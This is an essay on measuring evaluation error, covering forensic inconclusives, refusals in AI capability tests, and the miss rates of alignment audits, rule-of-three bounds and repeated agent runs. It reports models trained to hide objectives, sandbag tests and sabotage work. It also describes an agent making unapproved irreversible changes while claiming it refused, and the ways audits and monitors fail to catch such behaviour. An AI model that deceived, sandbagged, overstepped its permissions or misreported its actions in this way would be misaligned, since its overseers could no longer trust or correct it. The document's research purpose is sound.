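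examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

The share is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Real examiners judge different sets of items, so Luby and Kadane estimate the two variances with a model from educational testing that gives each examiner a tendency to decide and each item a difficulty. They then add the examiners' share of the inconclusive answers to the errors and call the result a failure rate.

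| | Inconclusives counted as correct | Examiners' share of inconclusives | Failure rate | Inconclusives counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 54.8% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 20.0% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 36.7% | 11.6% | 25.5% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 86.9% | 50.7% | 58.3% |

The bullet rows include only examiners who eliminated at least one gun based on its individual marks. Even among these examiners, whether a pair of bullets from different guns got a definite answer depended much more on the examiner than on the bullets.

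In *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann welcomes the attention to individual answers but questions the failure rate. He asks how a fraction of inconclusive answers can become errors when added together if no single one can be an error. He also objects to treating inconclusiveness as a property of an item, as difficulty is, because "inconclusive" is something an examiner reports.

The method also has the weakness of measuring disagreement between examiners rather than excessive caution. If every examiner were equally overcautious, the variance between them would be zero and none of the inconclusive answers would count against them. The method also attributes more of the inconclusive answers to examiners when a study's items are similarly difficult, because the items vary less. The failure rate is useful for showing where examiners' habits differ, but I would not replace an error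 rate with it.

### One handwriting study, four error rates

*On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) recalculated the results of a study in which 86 examiners compared handwriting samples. The examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers, and in 114 of them definitely attributed the samples to the same writer, a false positive rate of 3.1%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raised the rate to 3.6%. Also counting as errors the 147 cases in which examiners said that the same person "probably" wrote both samples raised it to 8.2%. Some examiners declined to compare some of their assigned samples. Among those who compared all of them, the rate was 9.1%.

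Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), who ran the study, wrote in *Reply to Kukucka* that they counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct, and that an appendix already gave the rate without them. They also defended separating "probably" from "definitely", since examiners use the two to convey different strengths of evidence. Kukucka argued for merging them on the grounds that jurors respond to both in much the same way. Both positions are defensible, and readers can choose between them only because the study published its counts.

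### Refusals in AI tests

A refusal in a capability test shows that a model was unwilling to do the task, but not whether it was able to. In Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, the model had to run a social media campaign over several simulated weeks, either to discourage voters or to inflame social divisions. The fully trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused. A "helpful-only" variant, which had less training to avoid harm, reached median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the highest difficulty. An evaluator who tested only the fully trained version and scored its refusals as failures would have found no capability.

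Anthropic had the same difficulty in its biology and chemistry tests, where refusals lowered some scores. It therefore took several of the results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. Anthropic reports that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on "a small fraction" of the sensitive biology tasks. It believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions, and it may be right, but a count of the refusals for each test would let readers check. Such a count would still miss any case where a model attempted a task and deliberately did it badly.

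The meaning of a refusal depends on the test. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, it wanted the model to refuse, and the 90.3% refusal rate was the score. In the invented test of office tasks, a model that refuses the whole task never has to decide whether to take the forbidden shortcut. That run is a missing observation, and counting it as good behaviour would make the model look more reliable than the evidence warrants.

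Sometimes a different model answers in place of the one under test. Anthropic's safeguards pass some risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material the model reads. In one test, 9.26% of attempts at prompt injection against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of the attacks in those requests succeeded.

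The 9.26% is a fair estimate for the whole product under that attack, since its users would also get the older model's answers. It is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 alone. The zero doesn't establish how robust Fable 5.1 is either, because the 369 requests were those the safeguards let through, and they may have contained weaker attacks.

### Crashed runs and broken tasks

Crashed and timed-out runs do little harm to an estimate if they occur at random, but in a misbehaviour test they may not be random. For example, a model that deletes files without permission might delete one that the test software needs and crash the run. Evaluators who discarded all crashed runs would then discard the evidence of that violation. Khan and Carriquiry simulated skipped comparisons and showed how large the effect on an estimate can be.

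Time-outs in capability tests tend to happen on the longest tasks, which may be the ones most relevant to serious harm. A time-out counts as a failure if the test is meant to measure what the model can do within the time limit. It counts as a missing result if someone misusing the model could let it run for longer.

Evaluators also drop tasks that turn out to be broken, for example because the grading program rejects correct answers. This is reasonable, but a task that no model solves can look broken when it is only difficult, and evaluators are more likely to inspect results that surprise them. They can reduce these risks by writing down what counts as broken before the test and checking solved and unsolved tasks alike. They should also report the result with and without the dropped tasks.

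Repeating faulty runs is better than discarding them. Gray Swan, the company that supplied the prompt-injection attacks, found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used the models' thinking mode because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and published results with the correct settings.

### When a developer calls a result inconclusive

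The influence-campaign scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the campaign's targets, so nobody knows whether real people would have responded the same way.

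The second reason is strong, because the threshold is partly defined by effects on people. The first is less reassuring. A test that is too easy could give a high score to a model below the threshold, but it could equally fail to show how far above the threshold a model is. The helpful-only variants of three earlier models had scored between 18.5 and 26, so the test showed a clear increase.

As the cartridge-case study showed, an inconclusive result can still be evidence. Its weight depends on how often models above and below the threshold would produce it, which nobody has measured for this test. A near-maximum score is probably more common among models that have the capability, so the result should make a reader somewhat more concerned. Developers can make such labels easier to trust by publishing, before the test, which results they will treat as positive, negative or inconclusive. Readers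 could then check method conformance, meaning whether the developers followed their own procedure.

### A worked example and a rule for reporting

Suppose that evaluators give a model 100 dangerous-capability tasks. It solves 10, fails 60 and refuses 30.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Left out | 10 / 70 | 14% |
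| Counted as successes | 40 / 100 | 40% |

The 10% figure measures how often this version of the model completed a task. Using it to estimate ability means assuming that the model could not have done any of the tasks it refused. Using the 14% figure means assuming that the model would have solved refused tasks at the same rate as the others, or about 4 of the 30. That is doubtful if the model refuses the tasks that look most dangerous and those differ in difficulty from the rest. The 40% figure is an upper limit and probably far too high, but the test results alone cannot rule it out.

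A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it does not account for missing results. The 95% interval for 10 successes in 70 tasks runs from about 8% to 24%, well short of the highest possible rate of 40%. More tasks would narrow the interval but not the gap between the lowest and highest possible rates, which always equals the share of results that are missing, here 30 percentage points.

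If the developer's threshold for concern were 30%, the first two rates would fall below it and the third above. The evaluators could resolve this disagreement by giving the refused tasks to a helpful-only version of the model. If that version solved 9 and failed 21, the combined rate would be 19%, with no results missing. The evaluators should also give it the other 70 tasks, to check that it is as capable as the version the developer plans to release.

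A developer should therefore publish the count of every outcome, a main rate calculated by a rule fixed in advance, and the worst case. For a negative finding, the worst case treats every missing result as a success at the dangerous task or as a violation. Luby and Kadane note that US Food and Drug Administration guidance on diagnostic tests effectively uses the same approach, counting inconclusive results as correct for the lower bound on the error rate and as incorrect for the upper bound. If the worst case is still below the threshold, the missing results cannot overturn the conclusion. If it is above, the developer needs to recover some of the missing results or make a weaker claim.

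In the invented test, suppose that 30 of the 600 runs had crashed. The observed rate would be zero violations in 570 runs, and the worst case would be 30 in 600, or 5%. If the crashed runs were all ten runs of three scenarios, the developer would know nothing about how the model behaves in those scenarios. The calculations that follow assume that all 600 runs finished and that the grader reached a verdict on each, so the observed rate and the worst case for missing results are both zero.

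## Measuring the miss rate on models known to have the behaviour

To measure the miss rate of the invented test, the developer needs known positives, cases that certainly have the property. Forensic researchers could get these by taking two prints from the same finger. AI researchers have no comparable supply of models that misbehave unnoticed, so they make some. In an exercise called an auditing game, one group trains a model to have an unwanted trait, a second group examines the model without knowing what the trait is, and the first group checks whether the second has found it. Researchers call models trained this way "model organisms".

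### Blind audits of a few models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., March 2025) describes how four teams searched a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a hidden objective. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a human judge would. To create the hidden objective, the researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 odd mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Further training made it less likely to reveal that aim.

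To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to the reward-model mistakes and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but without one interpretability tool | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Could only send the model prompts | More than 70 | No |

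The hours for the first three teams are the time each took to discover the fictional documents, after which the rest was easy. Team 4 never discovered them and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

All four teams examined the same model with different access to it, so it would be wrong to report three successes out of four as a detection rate of 75%. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts is in the same position as Team 4, and the other three teams' success isn't evidence that such an evaluator would succeed.

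Later audits included some models without the behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave investigators five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some capability tests. A password restored their full performance, which proved they had the ability. The other three had harmless oddities that might attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the investigators had flagged four of the five models, and the only one they cleared was deliberately underperforming. They identified that model in a second phase, when they could also train the models, but still misclassified three of the five.

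In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade the audit, and added two benign models. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts showed clear sabotage by the other two, but it did not stand out in the averages because all five models also misbehaved in other, more erratic ways.

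| Audit | Models with the property that investigators found | Models without it that they wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent and human | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The right-hand column is necessary because an investigator who flags every model will never miss a positive. The counts are also too small to give a useful rate. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 63%. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

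### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of known positives in this line of work. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be generating training data.

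The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained half the models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 fictional documents describing a model that behaves this way. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the project, at this stage the document-trained models revealed the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the transcript-trained models in response to about 9%.

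A second round of training therefore taught the models to conceal the behaviour. The milder version used only examples of answers that did not reveal it. The stronger version, a method called KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining the two ways of planting each behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model until it had generated 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then submitted ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times with each set of tools on each model, so each percentage below summarises 896 investigations.

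| What the agent could use | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Chat and "honesty" steering | 22.3% | 77.7% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. All three can bring out things that the model would not reveal in an ordinary reply. Steering changes the model's internal activity, in this case to make its answers more honest.

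Much of the three best tools' success came from automation. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. When the agent had to operate the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). In two-thirds of the investigations that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it separately and still not help an investigator agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent misinterpreted the evidence. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Other tools misled the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Evaluators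 should therefore measure the miss rate of the whole procedure, including the person or model that interprets the evidence.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% of investigations of transcript-trained models with the stronger kind. Automated text completion, the best tool overall, missed about 15% of the behaviours in document-trained models. Its overall score implies that it missed about 69% in transcript-trained models, even though both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours.

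These percentages are for one small model with a fixed budget, and a stronger investigator would probably find more. They also don't measure false alarms, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Some of its successes may be lucky, since an agent that included flattery in every list would be right about the flattery models without examining them.

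### Seventeen out of twenty

The developer in the running example can use the same approach. Suppose its evaluators train 20 models to take forbidden shortcuts and mix them with 20 models without that training. A colleague keeps the list of which models are which. Each of the 40 models goes through the same 60 scenarios 10 times, and a model fails if the grader flags any of its 600 runs. If 17 of the 20 models trained to take shortcuts fail, the test's measured sensitivity is 85% and its miss rate is 3 in 20, or 15%.

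The 95% interval for that miss rate runs from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were at the upper end, a test would have only a 2.5% chance of missing three or fewer models out of 20, and if it were at the lower end, the test would have the same chance of missing three or more. This is called the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, and it is suitable for small samples.

With a base rate of one half, the chance that a passing model has the property is 3% at the low end of this interval for the miss rate and 29% at the high end, compared with the earlier figure of 13.6%. Testing 100 planted models and missing 15 would narrow the interval to between 9% and 24%.

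Like repeated runs of one scenario, models made with the same training recipe are not fully independent. If the evaluators had used only five recipes for the 20 models, the interval would understate the real uncertainty.

The specificity estimate comes from the 20 models without the behaviour. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the false positive rate is 5%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 25%. This uncertainty affects a negative finding much less. With a miss rate of 15%, a pass multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 0.15 if the specificity is nearly perfect and by only 0.20 if it is 75%.

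### How detection depends on the amount of danger

A single miss rate also hides differences between positives. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) illustrate this with a mathematical model of dangerous-capability tests in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and assume evaluators have tests aimed at every level. The evaluators estimate an AI model's danger as the highest level at which any test detects it.

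Their sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), expresses how good the tests are around level *y*. Take a thin band of the scale with width d*y*. If the model is capable of that level of danger, the tests in the band reveal it with probability *r*(*y*) d*y* and miss it with probability 1 − *r*(*y*) d*y*. Evaluators fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold *T* only if they miss in every band between *T* and the model's true level *Y*. Multiplying the probabilities for all these bands gives

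chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from *T* to *Y*.

If the sensitivity has the same value *k* everywhere, this becomes *e*^(−*k*(*Y* − *T*)). With *k* = 0.5, the tests miss 61% of models one unit above the threshold, 37% of those two units above and 8% of those five units above. They will almost certainly miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold. For models high on the scale, the estimate is also too low by about 1/*k* on average, or two units here. A negative finding therefore gives a lower bound on the danger, and the true level is probably somewhat higher.

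Bova and colleagues illustrate how having fewer tests at the dangerous end of a scale raises the chance of missing a threshold crossing. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, even their less sensitive set of tests has a chance of just under 0.1 of missing the crossing altogether if its sensitivity is constant. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to write harder tests, the chance rises to 0.4. It exceeds 0.8 if the threshold lies beyond the point where the tests become sparse.

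The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that *r*(*y*) is hard to work out for real tests. Their model allows no false positives and assumes that misses at different levels are independent. An AI model that sandbags on every test would break the independence assumption, just as badly distorted fingerprints broke the assumption that two examiners err independently. The chance of missing the danger would then be higher than the formula gives.

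### Severe cases and mild ones

Medical researchers know this problem as spectrum bias. Severe disease is usually easier to diagnose than mild disease, so a test looks more sensitive when researchers try it on very ill patients. The risk is greatest in case-control studies, which recruit people with a confirmed diagnosis separately from healthy volunteers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues. In that review, case-control designs overstated diagnostic performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. (The measure was an odds ratio that combines sensitivity and specificity, so sensitivity itself didn't triple.)

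Another example comes from police officers trained to recognise drug use from a person's behaviour and physical signs. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports that, in a laboratory study of their accuracy, these officers were worse at spotting people on lower doses than on higher doses of every drug tested at more than one dose. The accuracy figures highlighted in the laboratory study came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

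The bias varies in size. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled several studies of a test for tuberculosis of the spine, then removed the four that had recruited people with no suspected disease as controls. The results barely changed, and sensitivity in the remaining five studies was 80%. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interval ran from 59% to 92% and healthy controls mainly distort specificity.

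Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, distinguish differences in sensitivity between groups of patients from differences that change what a result means. For a negative result, a difference in sensitivity usually changes the meaning too. If a test has a sensitivity of 85% for blatant misbehaviour and 40% for subtle misbehaviour, with a specificity of 95% for both, a pass reduces the odds of blatant misbehaviour to about a sixth of their prior value, but the odds of subtle misbehaviour only to about two-thirds.

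A study of planted models is a case-control study, since the researchers create the positives separately and decide how severe they are. In the running example, a planted model that takes the shortcut in 5% of runs will take it about 30 times in 600 runs, so the grader has many chances to notice. A model that takes it once in 1,000 runs will more often than not finish the test without taking it. If all 20 planted models took the shortcut in about 5% of runs, the developer can infer very little from the 15% miss rate about models that take it this rarely.

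Medical researchers sometimes have no better option than a case-control design. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde and colleagues explain that they used one for hearing tests at school entry because so few children had the condition. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem, but they can at least plant the behaviour at several strengths and report a miss rate for each.

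### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises in ordinary training

Even a planted model with the right severity may be easier or harder to catch than one that picked up the behaviour by accident. There is good evidence that planting can make detection easier. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after training on a narrow topic. In 33 planted models, the difference revealed the training topic, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The researchers concluded that ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data, would leave a much weaker signal. Their result matters most for tests that examine a model's internal activity and can compare it with that of an earlier version.

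The 2025 audit had a similar weakness. All three successful teams found training documents that explicitly described the hidden objective, but an objective that emerges by accident may never be written down. The model that wrote the fictional documents also kept reusing certain names, and Team 3 first found the documents by searching for one of them, "Carlos Mendoza". Marks and colleagues think the team would have succeeded anyway.

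Planting a behaviour can also leave side effects, which a test may detect instead of the behaviour. In the first version of AuditBench, a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training taught some models to continue past their own answers and invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with that training. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The agent could not succeed by spotting the fault alone, because it had to name the planted behaviour, but in a pass-or-fail test the fault might have made the affected models easy to pick out.

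Other features of planted models make them harder to catch. Researchers often train them to withstand questioning, which may be unrealistic. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their sandbaggers, so these models could underperform without writing out a plan that investigators could read. A model that began sandbagging by accident might write one out. In the saboteur audit, the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. If they had behaved as well, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

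Nobody knows whether planting a behaviour makes it easier or harder to detect overall, and the answer probably depends on the test. In AuditBench, changing only the method of planting moved the best tool's miss rate from about 15% to 69%, so the effect could be large. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend trying every auditing tool on models made in several ways.

In my view, a poor result on planted models is more informative than a good one when the behaviour is blatant. The three sabotaging models did little to conceal what they were doing, so an automated audit that reports only one of them has a weakness. Catching all three with a human's help shows that the audit works on open sabotage, but gives much less reason to expect it to catch a model that sabotages subtly or behaves well when it recognises a test.

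Evaluators can add models that misbehaved without anyone planting the behaviour, such as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's honeypot test. These models lack the artefacts of planting, but they are also a biased sample. Evaluators know about them only because a test or user caught them, so the sample leaves out the models hardest to catch.

### What to publish beside the miss rate

A reader who sees only "sensitivity 85%" cannot tell whether the figure applies to the model that the developer wants to release. The developer should say that the figure comes from 17 of 20 models, give the interval, and explain how those models were made, including the starting model, the kind of training data and any training in concealment. Results for each method should be in separate rows, even if each row covers only a few models.

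The strength of the behaviour needs to be measured independently of the test under study. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to provoke its behaviour and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The developer in the example could give each planted model a direct opportunity to take a forbidden shortcut and report how often the model takes it.

Readers also need to know what each evaluator knew about the planted behaviour. Evaluators who know that a model has one will search longer than they would in routine work, and those who know which behaviour it is can go straight to it. Blinding matters less for an automatic grader with fixed instructions, but the people who wrote the instructions should not have seen transcripts from the models with planted behaviours first. The time, tools and access should match those of the real test, and the developer should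 describe any differences.

The developer should also report how many models without the behaviour were tested and how many of those the test flagged, and should describe the three models that passed despite having the behaviour. If all three took the shortcut in fewer than 1% of runs, while the 17 that failed took it in more than 10%, the test has a low miss rate for frequent violations and a high one for rare violations, so the overall rate of 15% is a poor estimate of both.

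## What a result of zero shows

With planted models, a developer can estimate how often its test catches a model that takes forbidden shortcuts. The 600 clean runs of the new model also limit how often that model could be taking them, and a simple statistical method gives the highest rate that is still plausible. That rate covers only violations the grader would flag, so it rises once the developer allows for those the grader misses.

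### The rule of three

Suppose that the model takes the shortcut at a rate *p* and that the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a completely clean set would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 600 runs the bound is 0.498%, or about 1 in 200. When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 for doctors who had seen no complications from a treatment.

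| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.498% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

This bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so some software will give an upper bound of 0.61% for the same 600 runs.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. One of the papers had called the operation "the method of choice". Eypasch and colleagues considered this premature or even irresponsible on the evidence of a single series.

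The true rate may be far lower than the bound. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) express the rule as a prediction that, after no events in *n* patients, three events in another *n* would be quite possible. The probability depends on which rates seemed likely beforehand. If all rates from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely, a second set of 600 runs would have an even chance of at least one violation and a one-in-eight chance of three or more.

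*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the bound as a cautious estimate. Suppose an older model took the shortcut in 0.1% of a very large number of runs. Comparing that figure with the new model's bound of 0.5% makes the new model look five times worse, although it has no recorded violations. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the test. But two standard priors meant to express ignorance disagree here. The uniform prior gives the new model an average rate of 0.17%, worse than the old model, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.08%, slightly better. The paper therefore recommends a prior that uses all the available information, which for an AI model would include the rates of its predecessors. That is good advice for a developer choosing between models, but the bound has an advantage in a published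 safety claim because the developer cannot improve it by choosing a favourable prior.

### When runs resemble one another

The 0.5% figure assumes 600 independent runs, but the ten runs of each scenario may give similar results. The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency within a task. A repeat run is as informative as a new scenario when ρ = 0 and adds nothing when ρ = 1.

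With *m* runs per scenario, the standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 600 runs are equivalent to about 214 independent ones and the upper bound rises to 1.4%.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of runs | Upper bound |
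|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the design effect as a rough guide but objects to putting the effective number of runs into the exact formula. That formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and the design effect is only an approximation based on variances. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, like the one the FBI and Ames researchers used for firearms examiners, with a separate violation rate for each scenario. With a correlation of 0.2, this model puts the bound for the invented test at 0.92%. At that correlation, other distributions of rates across scenarios could raise the bound to about 1.1% at most. The 1.4% figure is therefore cautious as well as simple, so the running example keeps it.

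The larger difficulty is that nobody can estimate the correlation from a zero count. Evaluators normally estimate it by comparing how much results vary between scenarios with how much they vary within them. When all 600 results are the same, there is no variation to compare. Official statisticians face this problem in surveys too. A presentation on US health statistics from FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methodology, treats zero events as a special case.

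The developer therefore has to estimate the correlation from another source, such as the 17 planted models that produced violations in the same 60 scenarios. If a planted model takes the shortcut in nearly all runs of a few scenarios and never in the rest, the correlation is high. The new model might follow a different pattern, so the developer should show the bound for several correlation values, as in the table.

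For a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios lowers the bound more than repeating them does. At a correlation of 0.2, using 6,000 runs to repeat the same 60 scenarios 100 times each would lower the bound only from 1.4% to 1.0%. Using them to run 600 scenarios 10 times each would lower it to 0.14%.

Readers can make these adjustments only if they know what the developer counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts that drew a bad response. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that can draw a bad response, but can't work out what share of responses were bad. Kaur reviewed documents from nine developers, and none reported how far repeated results depended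 on one another.

### Agents that do damage only some of the time

Khurdi (2026) measured this dependence directly in *No Task Fails Every Time*, a study of 2,128 runs by nine models. The models worked as agents on 20 tasks in a simulated company, mostly 8 or 16 times per task. Each run started from a fresh copy of the company's database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task. In one task, the agent had to stop and wait for a Change Advisory Board to approve a change.

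Models from all six families did damage on the approval task in at least one run, but no model did damage on any task in every run. The worst cases did damage in 12 of 16 runs. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles a task safely. In the development pool (the four models Khurdi used while designing the study), 13 model-task pairs produced damage. A single run of one of these pairs would have been clean 80% of the time on average.

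Khurdi also tested three models that had played no part in the design. They produced only five damaging pairs, and a single run would have missed the damage 57.5% of the time. Weighting the pairs by how often they did damage would lower the 57.5% to 49.4%. The study's plan had required at least eight pairs for this comparison, so Khurdi calls the result underpowered and does not treat it as confirming the 80%. The 80% figure is less independent of the study's design, because it comes from the development models, which Khurdi had used to calibrate the tasks.

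Both figures probably understate how much one run misses. A pair entered the calculation only if it did damage at least once, and a pair that does damage in 1% of runs would usually complete eight runs without any. Khurdi also wrote the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary work. It also doesn't rule out tasks that always fail. None of the five held-out pairs failed every time, but the exact formula, which Khurdi applies here too, gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of damaging pairs that would.

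The correlation within a task was 0.21 across the 100 pairs from the held-out models and two Claude models, and 0.31 among the seven of those pairs that did damage. Khurdi cites 0.48 from an earlier benchmark, ClawsBench, but that figure is for graded scores rather than a yes-or-no outcome. The assumed 0.2 is therefore realistic but not especially cautious. At 0.48, the bound for the invented test would be 2.6%.

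Ten repeats per scenario help the invented test find moderately common violations. A model that takes the shortcut in 20% of a scenario's runs has an 11% chance of completing all ten without taking it. If the model takes the shortcut in 1% of runs, that chance is 90%.

Some of the damage did not appear in the agents' accounts. In 12 of its 16 runs on the approval task, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made an unapproved change and declared that it had refused. A grader that read only the model's messages would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Khurdi had hoped to present this mismatch as general among agents, but dropped the claim under a rule set before the held-out tests, because the two held-out models chosen to check it declared a refusal in only one of the 16 runs in which they did damage. The mismatch may be peculiar to Llama models, but it is easy to guard against wherever evaluators control the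 test environment. In the invented test, the grader should see the file and account logs as well as the model's description of its work.

### Planning a test that could show absence

Before testing, a developer should choose the rate it wants to rule out and calculate how many trials that requires. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluators state a threshold rate, *p*₀, and provisionally assume that the model's true rate is at least that high. They reject this assumption only if, were it true, the chance of seeing so few successes would be 5% or less. To reject it after seeing no successes, they need at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*₀) independent trials, which means 299 trials to rule out a rate of 1%, 598 for 0.5% and 2,995 for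 0.1%.

So the 600 runs are just enough to rule out a rate of 0.5%, if they are independent. But the plan's power, the chance that a sufficiently good model passes, is low. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the threshold, would complete 600 runs without a violation only 55% of the time. With about 1,260 runs, the evaluators could allow up to two violations and still rule out 0.5% at the same confidence. A model with a rate of 0.1% would then pass 87% of the time.

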